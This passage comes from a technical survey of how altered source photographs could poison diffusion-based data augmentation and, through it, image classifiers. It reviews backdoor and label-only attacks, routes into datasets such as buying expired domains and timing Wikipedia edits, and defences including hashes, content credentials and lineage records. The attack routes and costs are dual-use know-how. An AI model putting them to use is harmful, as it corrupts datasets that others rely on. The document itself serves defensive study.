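This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that a faint trigger had little effect on Stable Diffusion. The generators probably account for the difference. Beerens and colleagues trained a model from scratch on tiny greyscale images, apparently without a compressing encoder that would blur the perturbation. Their results on digits are therefore a poor guide to what a modern generator would learn from a few perturbed photographs.

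One particular classifier misclassifies the generated digits, but a person would agree with every label, so they are not dirty-label poisons either. Training a new classifier on them might harm or help it. Beerens and colleagues suggest using such pictures to make classifiers more robust, but they tested neither effect.

Pan and colleagues, in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023), trained diffusion models on data poisoned in the classic way, with trigger patches and changed labels. Some of the generated pictures didn't match their prompts, which is closer to the harm considered here. Such attacks require control over both the pictures and the accompanying text, as Wu and colleagues point out, but someone who posts photographs for others to label controls only the pictures.

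These results matter for augmentation when the builder adapts the generator to the source images before redrawing them, as in DA-Fusion and Diff-Mix. With five photographs per class, one planted photograph makes up 20% of the generator's training data for that class. If the proportional rule held, a fifth of the generated pictures would be affected, on top of those made directly from the planted one. But Beerens and colleagues trained every part of their model, while DA-Fusion learns only a new token for the prompt. A token has much less room to store a faint pattern, so the proportional rule is at best a starting guess for such tools.

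### An augmentation step that adds the pattern

An attacker can also target the code that runs the augmentation. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) showed that a malicious augmentation routine can plant a backdoor in a classifier even if the routine's input dataset is clean. Xiang and colleagues applied the idea to diffusion models. Their attacker adds a fixed trigger to the latent partway through generation, and the remaining denoising steps blend it into the image. The resulting images look normal and have correct labels.

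They tested the method, InvLBA, on six small datasets, with four generated pictures per source image. The poisoned pictures made up 20% of the target class. On average, the classifiers assigned 71.7% of triggered test pictures to the target class, ranging from 39.9% on a set of 196 car models to 98.3% on a small version of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Twenty people asked to pick the poisoned picture out of groups of five were wrong 80.2% of the time, about the 80% expected from random guessing.

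Purifying the pictures with a diffusion-based defence helped only partly. When Xiang and colleagues tried it on three of the datasets, the attack's success rate fell by 16 to 21 percentage points, to between 51% and 82%. A trigger drawn by one diffusion model may be harder for another to distinguish from the rest of the picture.

Older backdoor methods did badly on generated pictures. COMBAT, which adds a faint trigger to a picture's pixels, had an average success rate of 22.7% on natural photographs and only 7.9% on generated ones. The researchers added the trigger after the pictures had been generated, so the drop can't be explained by the generator removing it.

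Their explanation starts from how clean-label backdoors work. If a picture of a dog is easy to recognise, a classifier can learn "dog" from the animal and ignore the trigger. A good trigger makes the animal harder to recognise, so the classifier has to rely on the trigger instead. Xiang and colleagues measured how confident a clean classifier remained in the true class after they added a trigger:

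M = E[f_c(x + P(x))]

Here x is a picture of the target class c, P(x) is the trigger, and f_c is the probability the classifier gives class c. A lower M should make the attack easier. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, M was 0.33 for natural photographs and 0.45 for generated ones, as the explanation predicts.

Other figures fit less well. On a set of pet photographs, M was almost the same for natural and generated pictures (0.29 and 0.30), yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.1% to 4.4%. On the ImageNet subset, InvLBA had an M of 0.38, which is worse for the attacker than the 0.33 for natural photographs, but its success rate was 72% compared with COMBAT's 41%. These results don't refute the theory, because M appears in only one term of the theoretical bound on the attack's error, but they suggest that M explains less of the difference than the paper implies.

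Someone who can only supply source images cannot use InvLBA itself. They have to perturb the image before the tool encodes it and adds noise, and they don't know what that noise will be.

The weak results of the older methods are more relevant to such an outsider. To plant a backdoor through source images, the outsider would need a trigger that survives redrawing and then works on generated pictures. Stable Diffusion tends to lose faint, fine patterns, and COMBAT's trigger rarely worked on generated pictures even when the attacker could add it directly. A backdoor isn't impossible, since more of a pattern might survive at low noise strength, and a broad pattern might do better than a fine one. But the outsider probably has a better chance of making the generator draw the wrong class than of getting a hidden trigger into the training set.

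## How many wrong labels result and what they do to a classifier

An outsider who can make a generator draw the wrong class still needs to get enough altered photographs into a dataset to change what a classifier learns. Researchers have good evidence on how pictures enter datasets and on what wrong labels do to classifiers. They have not measured the share of generated pictures that change class, which is needed to connect the two, so any estimate of the damage has to assume a value for it.

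### Routes into a dataset

The simplest route is for the attacker to post altered photographs with truthful titles on a photo-sharing site and hope that somebody collects them. The odds may be decent for a small project on an unusual subject, because there are few pictures to choose from, but they are probably poor for a large web crawl.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated such odds for comments that an attacker posts on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they planted in simulation, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages.

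Nobody seems to have made the same estimate for altered photographs. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked the output of poisoning tools in real use into Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but covered only text and code. An estimate for photographs would also need to include how often the perturbation survives compression and resizing.

Lists of links give an attacker much more certainty. Many publishers of image datasets release only web addresses, each with a label or caption, because of copyright, privacy or storage costs. Users then download the pictures themselves, perhaps years later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that whoever controls an address at the time of download chooses the picture users receive, while the published label stays the same. They call this split-view poisoning. The easiest way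 to gain control of an address is to buy its domain name after it expires.

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned pictures. With $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of about 100,000 faces labelled with people's names. Older datasets were generally easier targets because more of their domains had lapsed.

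To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months, but returned an error message instead of an image. They also looked for domains that had new owners and now served different images. They found one in CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, where the new owner was a domain reseller showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, so there is no evidence that anyone has carried out this attack.

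The same study describes an attack on websites that anyone can edit. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but the official copies that developers download capture each article at a predictable time. An edit made just before that time stays in the copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring practical obstacles such as bans. The estimate is for text, but some link-based datasets include many images from Wikipedia.

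No later count of buyable domains seems to exist, but link-based datasets are still in use. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of the 372 million links it processed from DataComp, another large collection, returned a file. Most dead links are probably of no use to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found that expired domains held between 0.09% and 6.5% of each dataset's images, and only some of those domains were for sale. *Theia* (2026) collected 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a labelled dataset released as links, trying a new link whenever a download failed. A swapped picture downloads normally, so that step would not remove it.

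Innocent changes are also very common. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the 2018 files. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that about half the images in some datasets no longer match the originals after a year, for reasons such as website redesigns. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the problem by archiving its images, since other people can change what an open-web link returns.

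### Counting the wrong labels

Suppose the class "dog" has 100 source images and an attacker has perturbed 5 of them. The tool makes four pictures from each source (m = 4), and 60% of the pictures made from perturbed sources show another class. The 5 perturbed sources therefore give 20 generated pictures, 12 of which are mislabeled. The class holds 500 pictures, 100 original and 400 generated, so 2.4% of its labels are wrong. The perturbed originals are correctly labeled because they still show dogs.

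In general, let n be the number of source images, p the perturbed share of them, and s the share of their generated versions that change class. There are then p·n·m·s wrong labels among n·(1 + m) pictures, which makes the wrong share

p · s · m / (1 + m)

The last factor is always below 1: it is 0.5 for m = 1, 0.8 for m = 4 and 0.95 for m = 20. The share of wrong labels therefore stays below p even if every attempt succeeds. In the example, raising m from 4 to 20 increases the number of wrong labels from 12 to 60, but their share of the class rises only from 2.4% to 2.9%.

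The share of wrong labels also depends on how the builder mixes real and generated pictures. If each place in a training batch is equally likely to hold either kind, as in DA-Fusion, the share is p·s/2, or 1.5%, whatever m is. Training on generated pictures alone gives p·s, or 3%. Accidental drift would add more wrong labels. If 5% of the pictures generated from untouched sources also changed class, 4% of the labels would be wrong without any attack, and the attack would raise that to 6.2%.

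Many builders expand rare classes more than common ones, which helps an attacker. Suppose a class has only 20 photographs and the builder generates 24 new pictures from each, bringing the class to 500. One perturbed photograph then leads to about 14 wrong labels, or 2.9% of the class. The perturbed share of source photographs is still 5%, as before, but the attacker needed to perturb only one photograph instead of five.

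Suppose that nine other classes have 500 real photographs each and need no expansion. The altered photograph was one of 4,520 that the builder collected, or 0.02%. The 14 wrong labels make up 0.29% of the finished set of 5,000, which is 13 times the altered photograph's share of the collected set. Uniform expansion can't amplify the share in this way. However, 14 is an average. All 24 pictures come from the same source, and the attack probably succeeds or fails on them together, so a single attempt might produce no wrong labels or 24.

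The assumed success rate of 60% is probably too high for tools that name the true class in the prompt. In the GeNIe experiments, only 1.8% of the photographs redrawn with another class's prompt at a noise strength of 0.8 failed to take on that class. If a perturbation made a dog's latent identical to a cat's, the generator would start from the same input as it would for a real photograph of a cat, and with the prompt "a photo of a dog" it would nearly always draw a dog. At a rate of 1.8%, the 5 perturbed sources in the first example would give 0.4 wrong labels on average instead of 12. At a strength of 0.5, where 26.6% failed, they would give about 5.

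This isn't a strict limit, because a perturbation designed against the whole process, including the prompt, might produce more wrong labels than a real cat image would, and tools with filter-like prompts don't have this protection. But it suggests that with the most common designs, the attacker gets far fewer wrong labels than in the example.

Instead of perturbing the dog photograph, an attacker who controls a link could replace it with an ordinary photograph of a cat. The cat photograph would be mislabeled as a dog, but the versions generated from it with the dog prompt would mostly show dogs. Swapping therefore does at least as well as a perturbation that imitates a cat, and it requires no skill. Perturbing the photograph only makes sense if a person or a filter checks the collected pictures against their labels.

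### Random errors and repeated errors

Standard training, with its penalty of −log p, pushes a classifier's probabilities towards the frequencies of the labels among similar pictures. If a dataset contains 500 cats labelled "cat" and 12 labelled "dog", the ideal classifier gives "dog" a probability of 2.3% for a picture of a cat, but still answers "cat".

A classifier's answer changes only when a wrong label becomes the most common one for that kind of picture. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the other nine, this happens only when more than 90% of the labels are wrong. If all the errors are the same, such as cats labelled "dog", it happens at 50%. This is one reason classifiers tolerate random labelling mistakes fairly well. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which large models tolerated heavy random label noise, and other work in which a tiny number of deliberately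 chosen errors caused specific mistakes.

Source-image poisoning can produce either scattered or consistent label errors. An attacker who only wants the generator to draw something other than a dog might get 12 pictures of assorted animals and vehicles labeled "dog", perhaps one or two from each of the other classes. An attacker who always aims for cats gets 12 pictures of cats labeled "dog".

The average over all cats can hide a local problem. Pictures generated from one source tend to share a pose and a background. Suppose the 14 wrong pictures in the rare class all show cats on a blue sofa, and the dataset has only three other cats on blue sofas. Most pictures of cats on blue sofas are then labeled "dog", so the classifier may call those cats dogs and handle other cats normally. Nobody has measured this effect for augmented pictures, but it follows from how training works.

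An experiment by Carlini and colleagues shows how effective such concentration can be. They simulated the purchase of expired domains by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set, and then trained a model of the same type as CLIP on it. Attempts to make the model assign one particular picture to a chosen wrong class succeeded 60% of the time. Attempts to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. The simulated attacker couldn't change captions, so the researchers picked links whose captions already suited the aim. So few images were enough because they all targeted the answer for a single picture, and lowering accuracy on cats in general would take many more.

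The classifier's mistakes appear in a different class from the one the attacker tampered with. If perturbed dog photographs produce cats labelled "dog", the classifier learns to call some cats dogs. A builder who suspects the dog photographs and tests the classifier on dogs may find nothing wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide the problem too. With ten equally common classes, a ten-point drop in accuracy on cats lowers overall accuracy by only one point. Some confusion between similar classes is also normal. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) trained a classifier on correct CIFAR-10 labels, then tested it on pictures with an added trigger pattern it had never learned. It labeled 6.1% of the dogs as cats, but only 0.1% of the trucks as deer. A few extra points of confusion between dogs and cats would therefore look like ordinary error, while the same increase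 between trucks and deer would be obvious. Images of similar classes are probably also the easiest for an attacker to turn into one another.

The closest measurement of the effect on ordinary accuracy comes from Aiken and colleagues, who tested compromised generators on road signs. A share of wrong pictures similar to that in the examples above barely lowered ordinary accuracy. In the GeNIe tests at a strength of 0.5, about a quarter of the generated pictures did not show their intended class, and training on the generated pictures did more harm than good. A class with a handful of perturbed sources would be much closer to the road-sign case.

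### Backdoors made only of wrong labels

Wrong labels alone could also plant a backdoor, which would be more serious. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) demonstrated this with an attack called FLIP, which changes some labels but none of the training pictures. Until a few years ago, most researchers assumed that a backdoor required altered pictures as well. After the attack, the classifier labels a picture of a truck as "deer" when the picture contains the trigger.

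In FLIP, the attacker first backdoors a model in the ordinary way, using pictures with triggers and changed labels, and records how the model develops during training. The attacker then searches for labels on the clean pictures that would make a new model develop in the same way, and changes the labels where the search most strongly favours a wrong class. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 (50,000 training pictures in ten equal classes) with a faint wave pattern as the trigger.

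| Labels changed | Share of all labels | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.3% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.8% |

The results depended heavily on the classifier and the trigger. With 1,000 changed labels, the success rate was 81% on a second type of classifier and 48% on a third, and a trigger of three altered pixels worked 21% of the time. Dey and Islam repeated the attack with 1,500 changed labels and got almost the same result as the original study for the wave pattern (99.7%). With a small corner patch, they reached 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original. Their patch covered nine pixels, while Jha and colleagues describe a patch of that size in every corner, so the two tests may not have used the same trigger.

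Most of the changed labels were trucks relabelled as deer, though the method does not require this. Dey and Islam counted 1,297 trucks among the 1,500 relabelled pictures, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". About a quarter of all the truck pictures so ended up with a wrong label.

Source-image poisoning could in principle produce the same kind of error. An attacker would perturb photographs of deer so that the generator draws trucks, which then inherit the label "deer". But the attacker could not choose which trucks to mislabel, and FLIP relies on that choice. Jha and colleagues found that planting the backdoor by relabelling randomly chosen trucks took about ten times as many changes and reduced accuracy much more. FLIP also grew weaker when the attacker knew only part of the training set, and a source-image poisoner knows none of the generated pictures in advance, because they depend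 on random noise.

A backdoor is also unlikely because the attack produces too few wrong labels. If the first worked example affects one class in ten, the 12 wrong labels make up 0.24% of a dataset of 5,000. That is less than the smallest attack in the table, which worked 12.4% of the time with carefully chosen labels. To reach 2% of the dataset with the same 60% success rate and m = 4, an attacker would have to supply and perturb about 42% of the source images in the class. That many wrong labels would cause plenty of trouble even without a backdoor.

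*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) assumes an attacker much like the one behind FLIP, who can falsify existing labels but cannot add pictures. A source-image poisoner has the opposite powers, so label-only backdoors add little to the case against image-to-image augmentation. They are a real concern for builders who buy labels from crowd workers, the situation Jha and colleagues had in mind.

### Robust losses and strong augmentation

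Builders can train classifiers to tolerate wrong labels. The ordinary penalty is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the stored label. This penalty has no upper limit, so training adjusts the classifier heavily to fit the few pictures that contradict all the others. A robust loss limits the penalty, and the simplest version is 1 − p.

Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 for a cat labelled "dog", and a probability of 0.5 for a blurry dog with the correct label. The ordinary penalties are 4.6 and 0.69, so the wrong label counts nearly seven times as much. With the robust loss, the penalties are 0.99 and 0.5, so the wrong label counts about twice as much.

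The mathematics works out neatly for random errors. If there are K classes and a share η of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other classes, then the average robust penalty for pictures of class y is

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · (1 − p_y) + η

where p_y is the probability of the true class. The errors shrink the useful part of the penalty and add a constant, but the best answer is still y as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes. If all the errors turn "cat" into "dog", the average penalty for cats is

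1 − (1 − η) · p_cat − η · p_dog

and the best answer is "cat" only while η is below one half. These are the same limits as for the ordinary penalty. A robust loss therefore reduces the effort that training spends on exceptional pictures, but it can't rescue a case like the blue sofa, where the wrong label is in the majority. It also pays less attention to correctly labelled pictures that look unusual, and a rare class may consist largely of those. Nobody seems to have tried robust losses on pictures made from poisoned sources.

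Strong augmentation, the other common defense, has been tested on other kinds of poison. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) studied methods that mix training pictures without a generator. Mixup averages two pictures and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture onto another and divides the label between them in proportion to area.

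They first tested these methods against a CIFAR-10 backdoor triggered by a small patch. When every training picture of the target class carried the patch, CutMix lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 36% and raised ordinary accuracy from 85% to 94%. Mixup had no effect on the attack. CutMix often cuts through the patch or covers it, while mixup leaves the whole patch faintly visible.

The second test used a subtler attack, which slightly alters 1% of the training pictures to make the classifier mislabel one chosen test picture. The attack succeeded in 90% of runs without a defence, 75% with CutMix and 45% with mixup. When the attacker prepared for the defence, it succeeded in 60% of runs with CutMix and 72% with mixup. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so it is uncertain which of the two methods defends better.

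The title's claim about accuracy holds for mixup and CutMix, but not for the strongest defence in the study. That defence, a form of MaxUp, makes several versions of each picture with different parts blanked out and trains on the one the classifier handles worst. It cut the attack's success rate to 5%, or 20% against a prepared attacker, but also lowered ordinary accuracy from 92% to 86%.

In all these tests the harm came from a pattern in the pixels, which a defence can cut up or dilute. A cat image labelled "dog" has no such pattern. If mixup blends it equally with a truck image, the new label is half "dog" and half "truck", so the cat half is still mislabelled. Mixup makes it harder for a classifier to memorise individual bad labels, as Borgnia and colleagues note from earlier work, so it should help against isolated mistakes, but less against 14 similar cats that all have the same wrong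 label.

MaxUp might even make matters worse if a builder used generated pictures as the versions. The classifier would often do worst on the version with the wrong label, so MaxUp would tend to select mislabeled pictures for training.

### When the test set contains the same mistakes

Builders usually judge a classifier on a test set, which is data they hold back from training. If they generate the new pictures first and then split everything at random, versions of the same photograph end up in both the training set and the test set.

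In the rare-class example, 500 pictures were made from 20 photographs. If the builder holds back a fifth of the pictures for testing, only about 4 of the 100 test pictures are real photographs, and practically all 100 have close variants in the training set. The score therefore partly measures how well the classifier has memorized its training pictures.

About 3 of the 14 wrong labels also end up in the test set. A classifier that has learned to call those cats dogs is marked correct on all three, while a sound classifier is marked wrong, so the damaged classifier scores three points higher on this class. A builder who compares augmentation settings by this score would have a reason to prefer the most harmful one.

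The remedy is to split the source images first and generate pictures only from the training part. The test set should then consist of real photographs, ideally from a collection that the attacker couldn't reach. The split also gives an attacker who perturbs a single photograph a one in five chance of failing, because the photograph may land in the test part, where no pictures are generated from it. Its label would still be correct there, since it still shows a dog.

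Splitting the data first removes the false reassurance, but small projects may still be unable to detect the damage. If 4 of 20 photographs are held back for testing, each mistake lowers the score for the rare class by 25 percentage points, which makes that score close to useless. The harmful mistakes are made on photographs of cats, which may be more plentiful. But even with 100 real test photographs of cats and an accuracy of about 90%, chance alone typically moves the score by three percentage points.

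### No test of the whole chain

No published experiment seems to have covered the full sequence: perturbing source images, redrawing them with an ordinary augmentation tool, giving the new images the source images' labels, and measuring a classifier trained on them. The closest studies each omit a different step.

Xiang and colleagues come closest, but their attacker works inside the generation step and the inherited labels stay correct. Lu and colleagues also measure the harm to a classifier, but they use no source images. In *VagueGAN*, Jhuma (2025) makes small, hidden changes to a generator's input to try to steer the output, including with a diffusion model. However, Jhuma measures success with the study's own score for the generated images, not by the errors of a classifier trained on them.

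The missing experiment would not be expensive. A researcher could redraw untouched copies of a few hundred photographs, perturbed copies, and copies with random grain added, then have people count the mislabelled results to find s. The researcher would then train a classifier on each of the three sets and test it on real photographs set aside at the start. A fourth set, with the same number of wrong labels introduced by hand, would show whether the generated mistakes do more harm than ordinary labelling mistakes.

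The experiment should count how often the classifier calls a cat a dog, rather than measure overall accuracy. In the FLIP results, 0.3% wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points, and a single poisoned class of the size in the first example would probably lower it no more. When Dey and Islam trained three classifiers on the same poisoned labels, accuracy varied by about 0.35 points from run to run, so the experiment would also need many training runs.

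## What provenance checks can and cannot establish

One way a dataset builder can guard against altered source images is to check their provenance, which means each file's origin and everything that has happened to it since. These checks can show who supplied a photograph and whether anyone has changed it since a known moment. The builder also needs to know whether the pixels are safe to feed to a generator, but provenance gives at best indirect evidence about that.

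### A valid signature on a perturbed photograph

Most provenance checks rely on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel value by 1 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

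A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. For a file x, the signer computes

s = Sign(private key, H(x))

where H is the hash function, and sends s along with the file. The recipient hashes the file that arrived and runs

Verify(public key, H(file), s)

This succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes.

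Suppose a photographer adds a PhotoGuard perturbation δ to her dog picture and then signs the result. Her signature covers H(x + δ), so it verifies for the perturbed file. The builder learns that the picture came from her and hasn't changed since she signed it, but a generator given the picture could still produce something other than a dog. A poisoner with a signing key would pass the same check.

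A signature is better evidence about the pixels when the camera makes it at the moment of capture, as some newer cameras can. An attacker computes a perturbation from a finished digital picture, so a file that hasn't changed since the camera signed it can't contain one unless the attacker photographed a perturbed picture on a screen or in print. Doing that would probably blur much of a faint pattern. But few collected pictures would meet this standard, because people often crop, brighten or shrink a photograph before posting it.

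### Four checks on three suspicious pictures

Besides comparing hashes, a builder can look for signed credentials, accept only approved sources, or keep stored copies. How well each check works depends on how the altered picture reaches the builder. Someone might perturb a photograph from a public dataset and repost it, or post a new perturbed photograph from an unknown account, or a dataset's link might return a different picture from the one the publisher labelled.

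| Check | Altered copy of a known photograph | New upload from an unknown account | Link that returns a different picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Detects the change if the builder has the original's hash and knows to compare it | Nothing to compare with | Detects the change |
| Content credential | Detects the change only if the old credential is still attached | Identifies the signer, if there is one | Detects nothing unless the builder expects a particular signer |
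| List of approved sources | Depends on who posted the copy | Rejects it if the list names accounts, may accept it if the list names whole sites | Accepts it, because the address is the same |
| Stored snapshot | Supplies the original, if the builder kept it | Preserves the perturbation | Supplies the old picture, if the builder stored it before the change |

Hashes work best for detecting that the file behind a link has changed. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends that publishers attach a hash to every file in a dataset and that downloaders discard any file that doesn't match. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the same comparison as a basic integrity check in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

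Hash checks are strict and can reject many harmless images. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again, discarding every mismatch would have removed 62% of the pictures still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the publisher computed the hash. If the photograph was already perturbed by then, every copy that passes the check contains the same perturbation.

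Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash gives similar values for pictures that look alike. It matches a resized copy of a photograph to the original, but it also tends to match a perturbed copy, since perturbations are faint by design. It is therefore more useful for finding originals than for detecting tampering. If a newly collected picture looks almost identical to one in a trusted archive but has a different cryptographic hash, the builder can use the archived version without working out whether an attack or ordinary compression caused the difference. The NSA and its partners recommend this kind of loose matching for another purpose, removing near-duplicates that make a model overfit.

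### Content credentials

A content credential is a signed statement, attached to a media file, about where the file came from, who edited it and with what tools. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The credential includes a hash of the picture, so a checker can tell whether the picture has changed since the last signature. The standard also lets an editing program list a new file's "ingredients", meaning the earlier files that went into it.

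Checking a credential involves verifying the signature, identifying the certificate holder, comparing the hash with the file, and reading the editing history. The first three steps are mathematical or administrative, but the last depends on the honesty of whoever wrote the history, since someone who perturbs a photograph could record the change as a colour adjustment. According to the NSA guidance, credentials provide context for judging authenticity but can't by themselves establish whether content is "true".

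Credentials are also easy to lose. They are usually stored in the file's metadata, so they disappear when software saves a new copy of a picture without the metadata. If a photo-sharing site recompresses an upload but keeps the old credential, the hash no longer matches unless the site signs the new version. How often credentials survive therefore depends on the site. A builder who wants to rely on them can upload a few signed pictures to each site, download them, and count how many still verify.

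A missing credential is weak evidence of an attack, because a genuine photograph may have lost its credential or never had one. Rejecting all photographs without credentials would also hurt a project that has only a few per class. For such a project, credentials are probably more useful as a reason to trust some photographs than as a reason to reject the rest.

### Approved sources and snapshots

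An allow-list limits collection to approved websites, accounts or people. The NSA and its partners call the choice of trusted domains for web crawls "ad-hoc and insufficient". They suggest consensus instead, where a developer could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to corrupt many of those sites.

A consensus rule, which accepts an image only if it appears on several websites, works better for famous landmarks than for leafy spurge. A drone photograph of a weed probably appears on one website, if any, so the rule would reject almost everything a small project needs. The builder also has to decide what counts as the same picture. Exact hashes wouldn't match harmless copies that had been recompressed, while loose matching would count the clean copies of a photograph as support for a perturbed copy.

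Allow-lists make more sense when the builder knows the people on them. Someone mapping weeds might get every photograph from five botanists, and could ask them whether they had run a protection tool on the files. If the botanists answered honestly, the builder would learn more from them than from a signature.

A snapshot is a stored copy of the data from a particular date. If the builder saves every picture at first download and trains only from the saved copies, later changes to a link can't affect the dataset. But the snapshot also keeps any manipulation already present on that date. For sites such as Wikipedia, where anyone can make an edit just before a scheduled copy, the NSA guidance suggests copying articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them. It also notes that subtle edits may "appear valid to human reviewers but impact machine understanding",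 which is also true of perturbed photographs.

The four checks can do little about a new perturbed photograph from an unknown account except refuse it. The NSA and its partners accept refusal as a consequence for web crawls, which have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data properly not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists.

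### What to record about each generated picture

If a bad source image passes the checks, the builder needs to find everything made from it. A lineage record links each generated picture to its source image, model, prompt and settings. The table shows a possible record for one of 24 pictures generated from a dog photograph.

| Field | Example entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | File name and hash | Removing exactly the right file |
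| Source image | Hash of the download and of the cropped version given to the tool | Finding every picture made from one source |
| Origin | Web address, account, download date, credential result | Finding other pictures from the same supplier |
| Label | "dog", inherited; name of the person who labelled the source | Telling an inherited label from a freshly checked one |
| Generator | Stable Diffusion 1.5, hash of its weights, any add-ons | Finding everything made with a compromised model |
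| Adaptation data | Hashes of photographs used to adjust the generator or learn a token | Finding pictures that a source influenced indirectly |
| Prompt | "a photo of a dog", from a fixed template | Finding pictures whose prompt did not name the class |
| Settings | Noise strength 0.8, 25 steps, software version | Comparing pictures made in different ways |
| Random seed | 40172 | Drawing the same picture again |
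| Use | Training set 3, classifier 12 | Deciding which classifiers to retrain |

In a provenance record, the source field should allow multiple entries because some tools combine several images. The adaptation field matters for DA-Fusion and Diff-Mix because they train on the photographs they later alter.

The random seed is the number from which the software generates its noise. With the same seed, settings, software and hardware, the tool should reproduce the stored picture almost exactly. If the result is quite different, either the record or the stored picture is wrong. An auditor can therefore test a sample of the records by regenerating the pictures.

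Even at 2 kilobytes per picture, the records for 5,000 pictures would fill only about 10 megabytes. Protecting them from later changes is harder. The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones unnoticed. It also recommends checking the database's certificate before each training run, and stopping the run for a full audit if the check fails.

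These protections work only if the entries were true when the software wrote them. An outsider who only posts photographs cannot influence the record, because the builder's own tool creates it. But an attacker who controls the augmentation code, as in the experiments by Xiang and colleagues, could write false entries from the start.

### Withdrawing a bad source

In the previous section's example, the rare class has 20 photographs and 24 pictures generated from each, for a total of 500 pictures. One photographer writes to say that she ran her photograph through a protection tool before posting it.

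The builder searches the source field for the original picture's hash and finds 24 pictures generated from it. Removing them and the original takes out 25 pictures, or 5% of the class. Some of the 24 may still show dogs, but the builder has good reason to drop those too, because the original's owner didn't want anyone to edit it.

The origin field shows that two other photographs came from the same account. The builder sets them aside, along with their 48 generated versions, until the account holder says whether she altered them too. That leaves 17 photographs and 408 generated pictures, 425 images in total.

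The problem is bigger if the adaptation field shows that the tool learned its "dog" token from all 20 photographs, because the perturbed one then had some influence on all 480 generated pictures. The influence may be slight, but it is safer to learn the token again without the doubtful photographs and regenerate the class. Finally, the builder uses the last field to find the classifiers trained on the withdrawn pictures and retrains them, since deleting a file doesn't undo what a classifier has learned from it.

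Without a record, the builder could look for generated pictures that resemble the perturbed photograph. This would be least reliable for the most harmful pictures, because one that changed from a dog to a cat probably looks less like its source than one that stayed a dog. The builder could also delete all 480 generated pictures and make new ones from the remaining photographs, which might take under an hour on a modern graphics card. A project this small can therefore manage without a detailed record if it keeps its source images separate. The record is more valuable when generation is slow, or when several datasets and classifiers share the same pictures.

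Sometimes the first sign of poisoning is a classifier's mistake rather than a message from a photographer. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack detected in a deployed model back to the responsible training examples. In an augmented dataset, this could lead only to a cat that the builder's own tool generated and labelled "dog". The builder then needs the lineage record to trace the generated cat back to the photograph somebody posted.

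### Official guidance in the United States

Neither of the American documents is binding. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced the joint guidance in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which encourages defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance.

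The joint guidance briefly addresses augmented pictures. It recommends a new database entry, with the changes documented, whenever someone resizes, crops or flips a stored item for augmentation and keeps the result. Those operations are examples, so the rule should reasonably also cover pictures redrawn by a generator. It exempts temporary changes, which would leave out a tool that generates pictures during training and never saves them. Such a tool needs at least a log of sources and seeds, because otherwise nobody can reconstruct the pictures used to train the classifier.

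Another rule in the guidance is that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so a picture generated from a confidential scan stays confidential. The rule concerns secrecy, but a builder could sensibly apply it to trust too, and treat a generated picture as no more reliable than its source.

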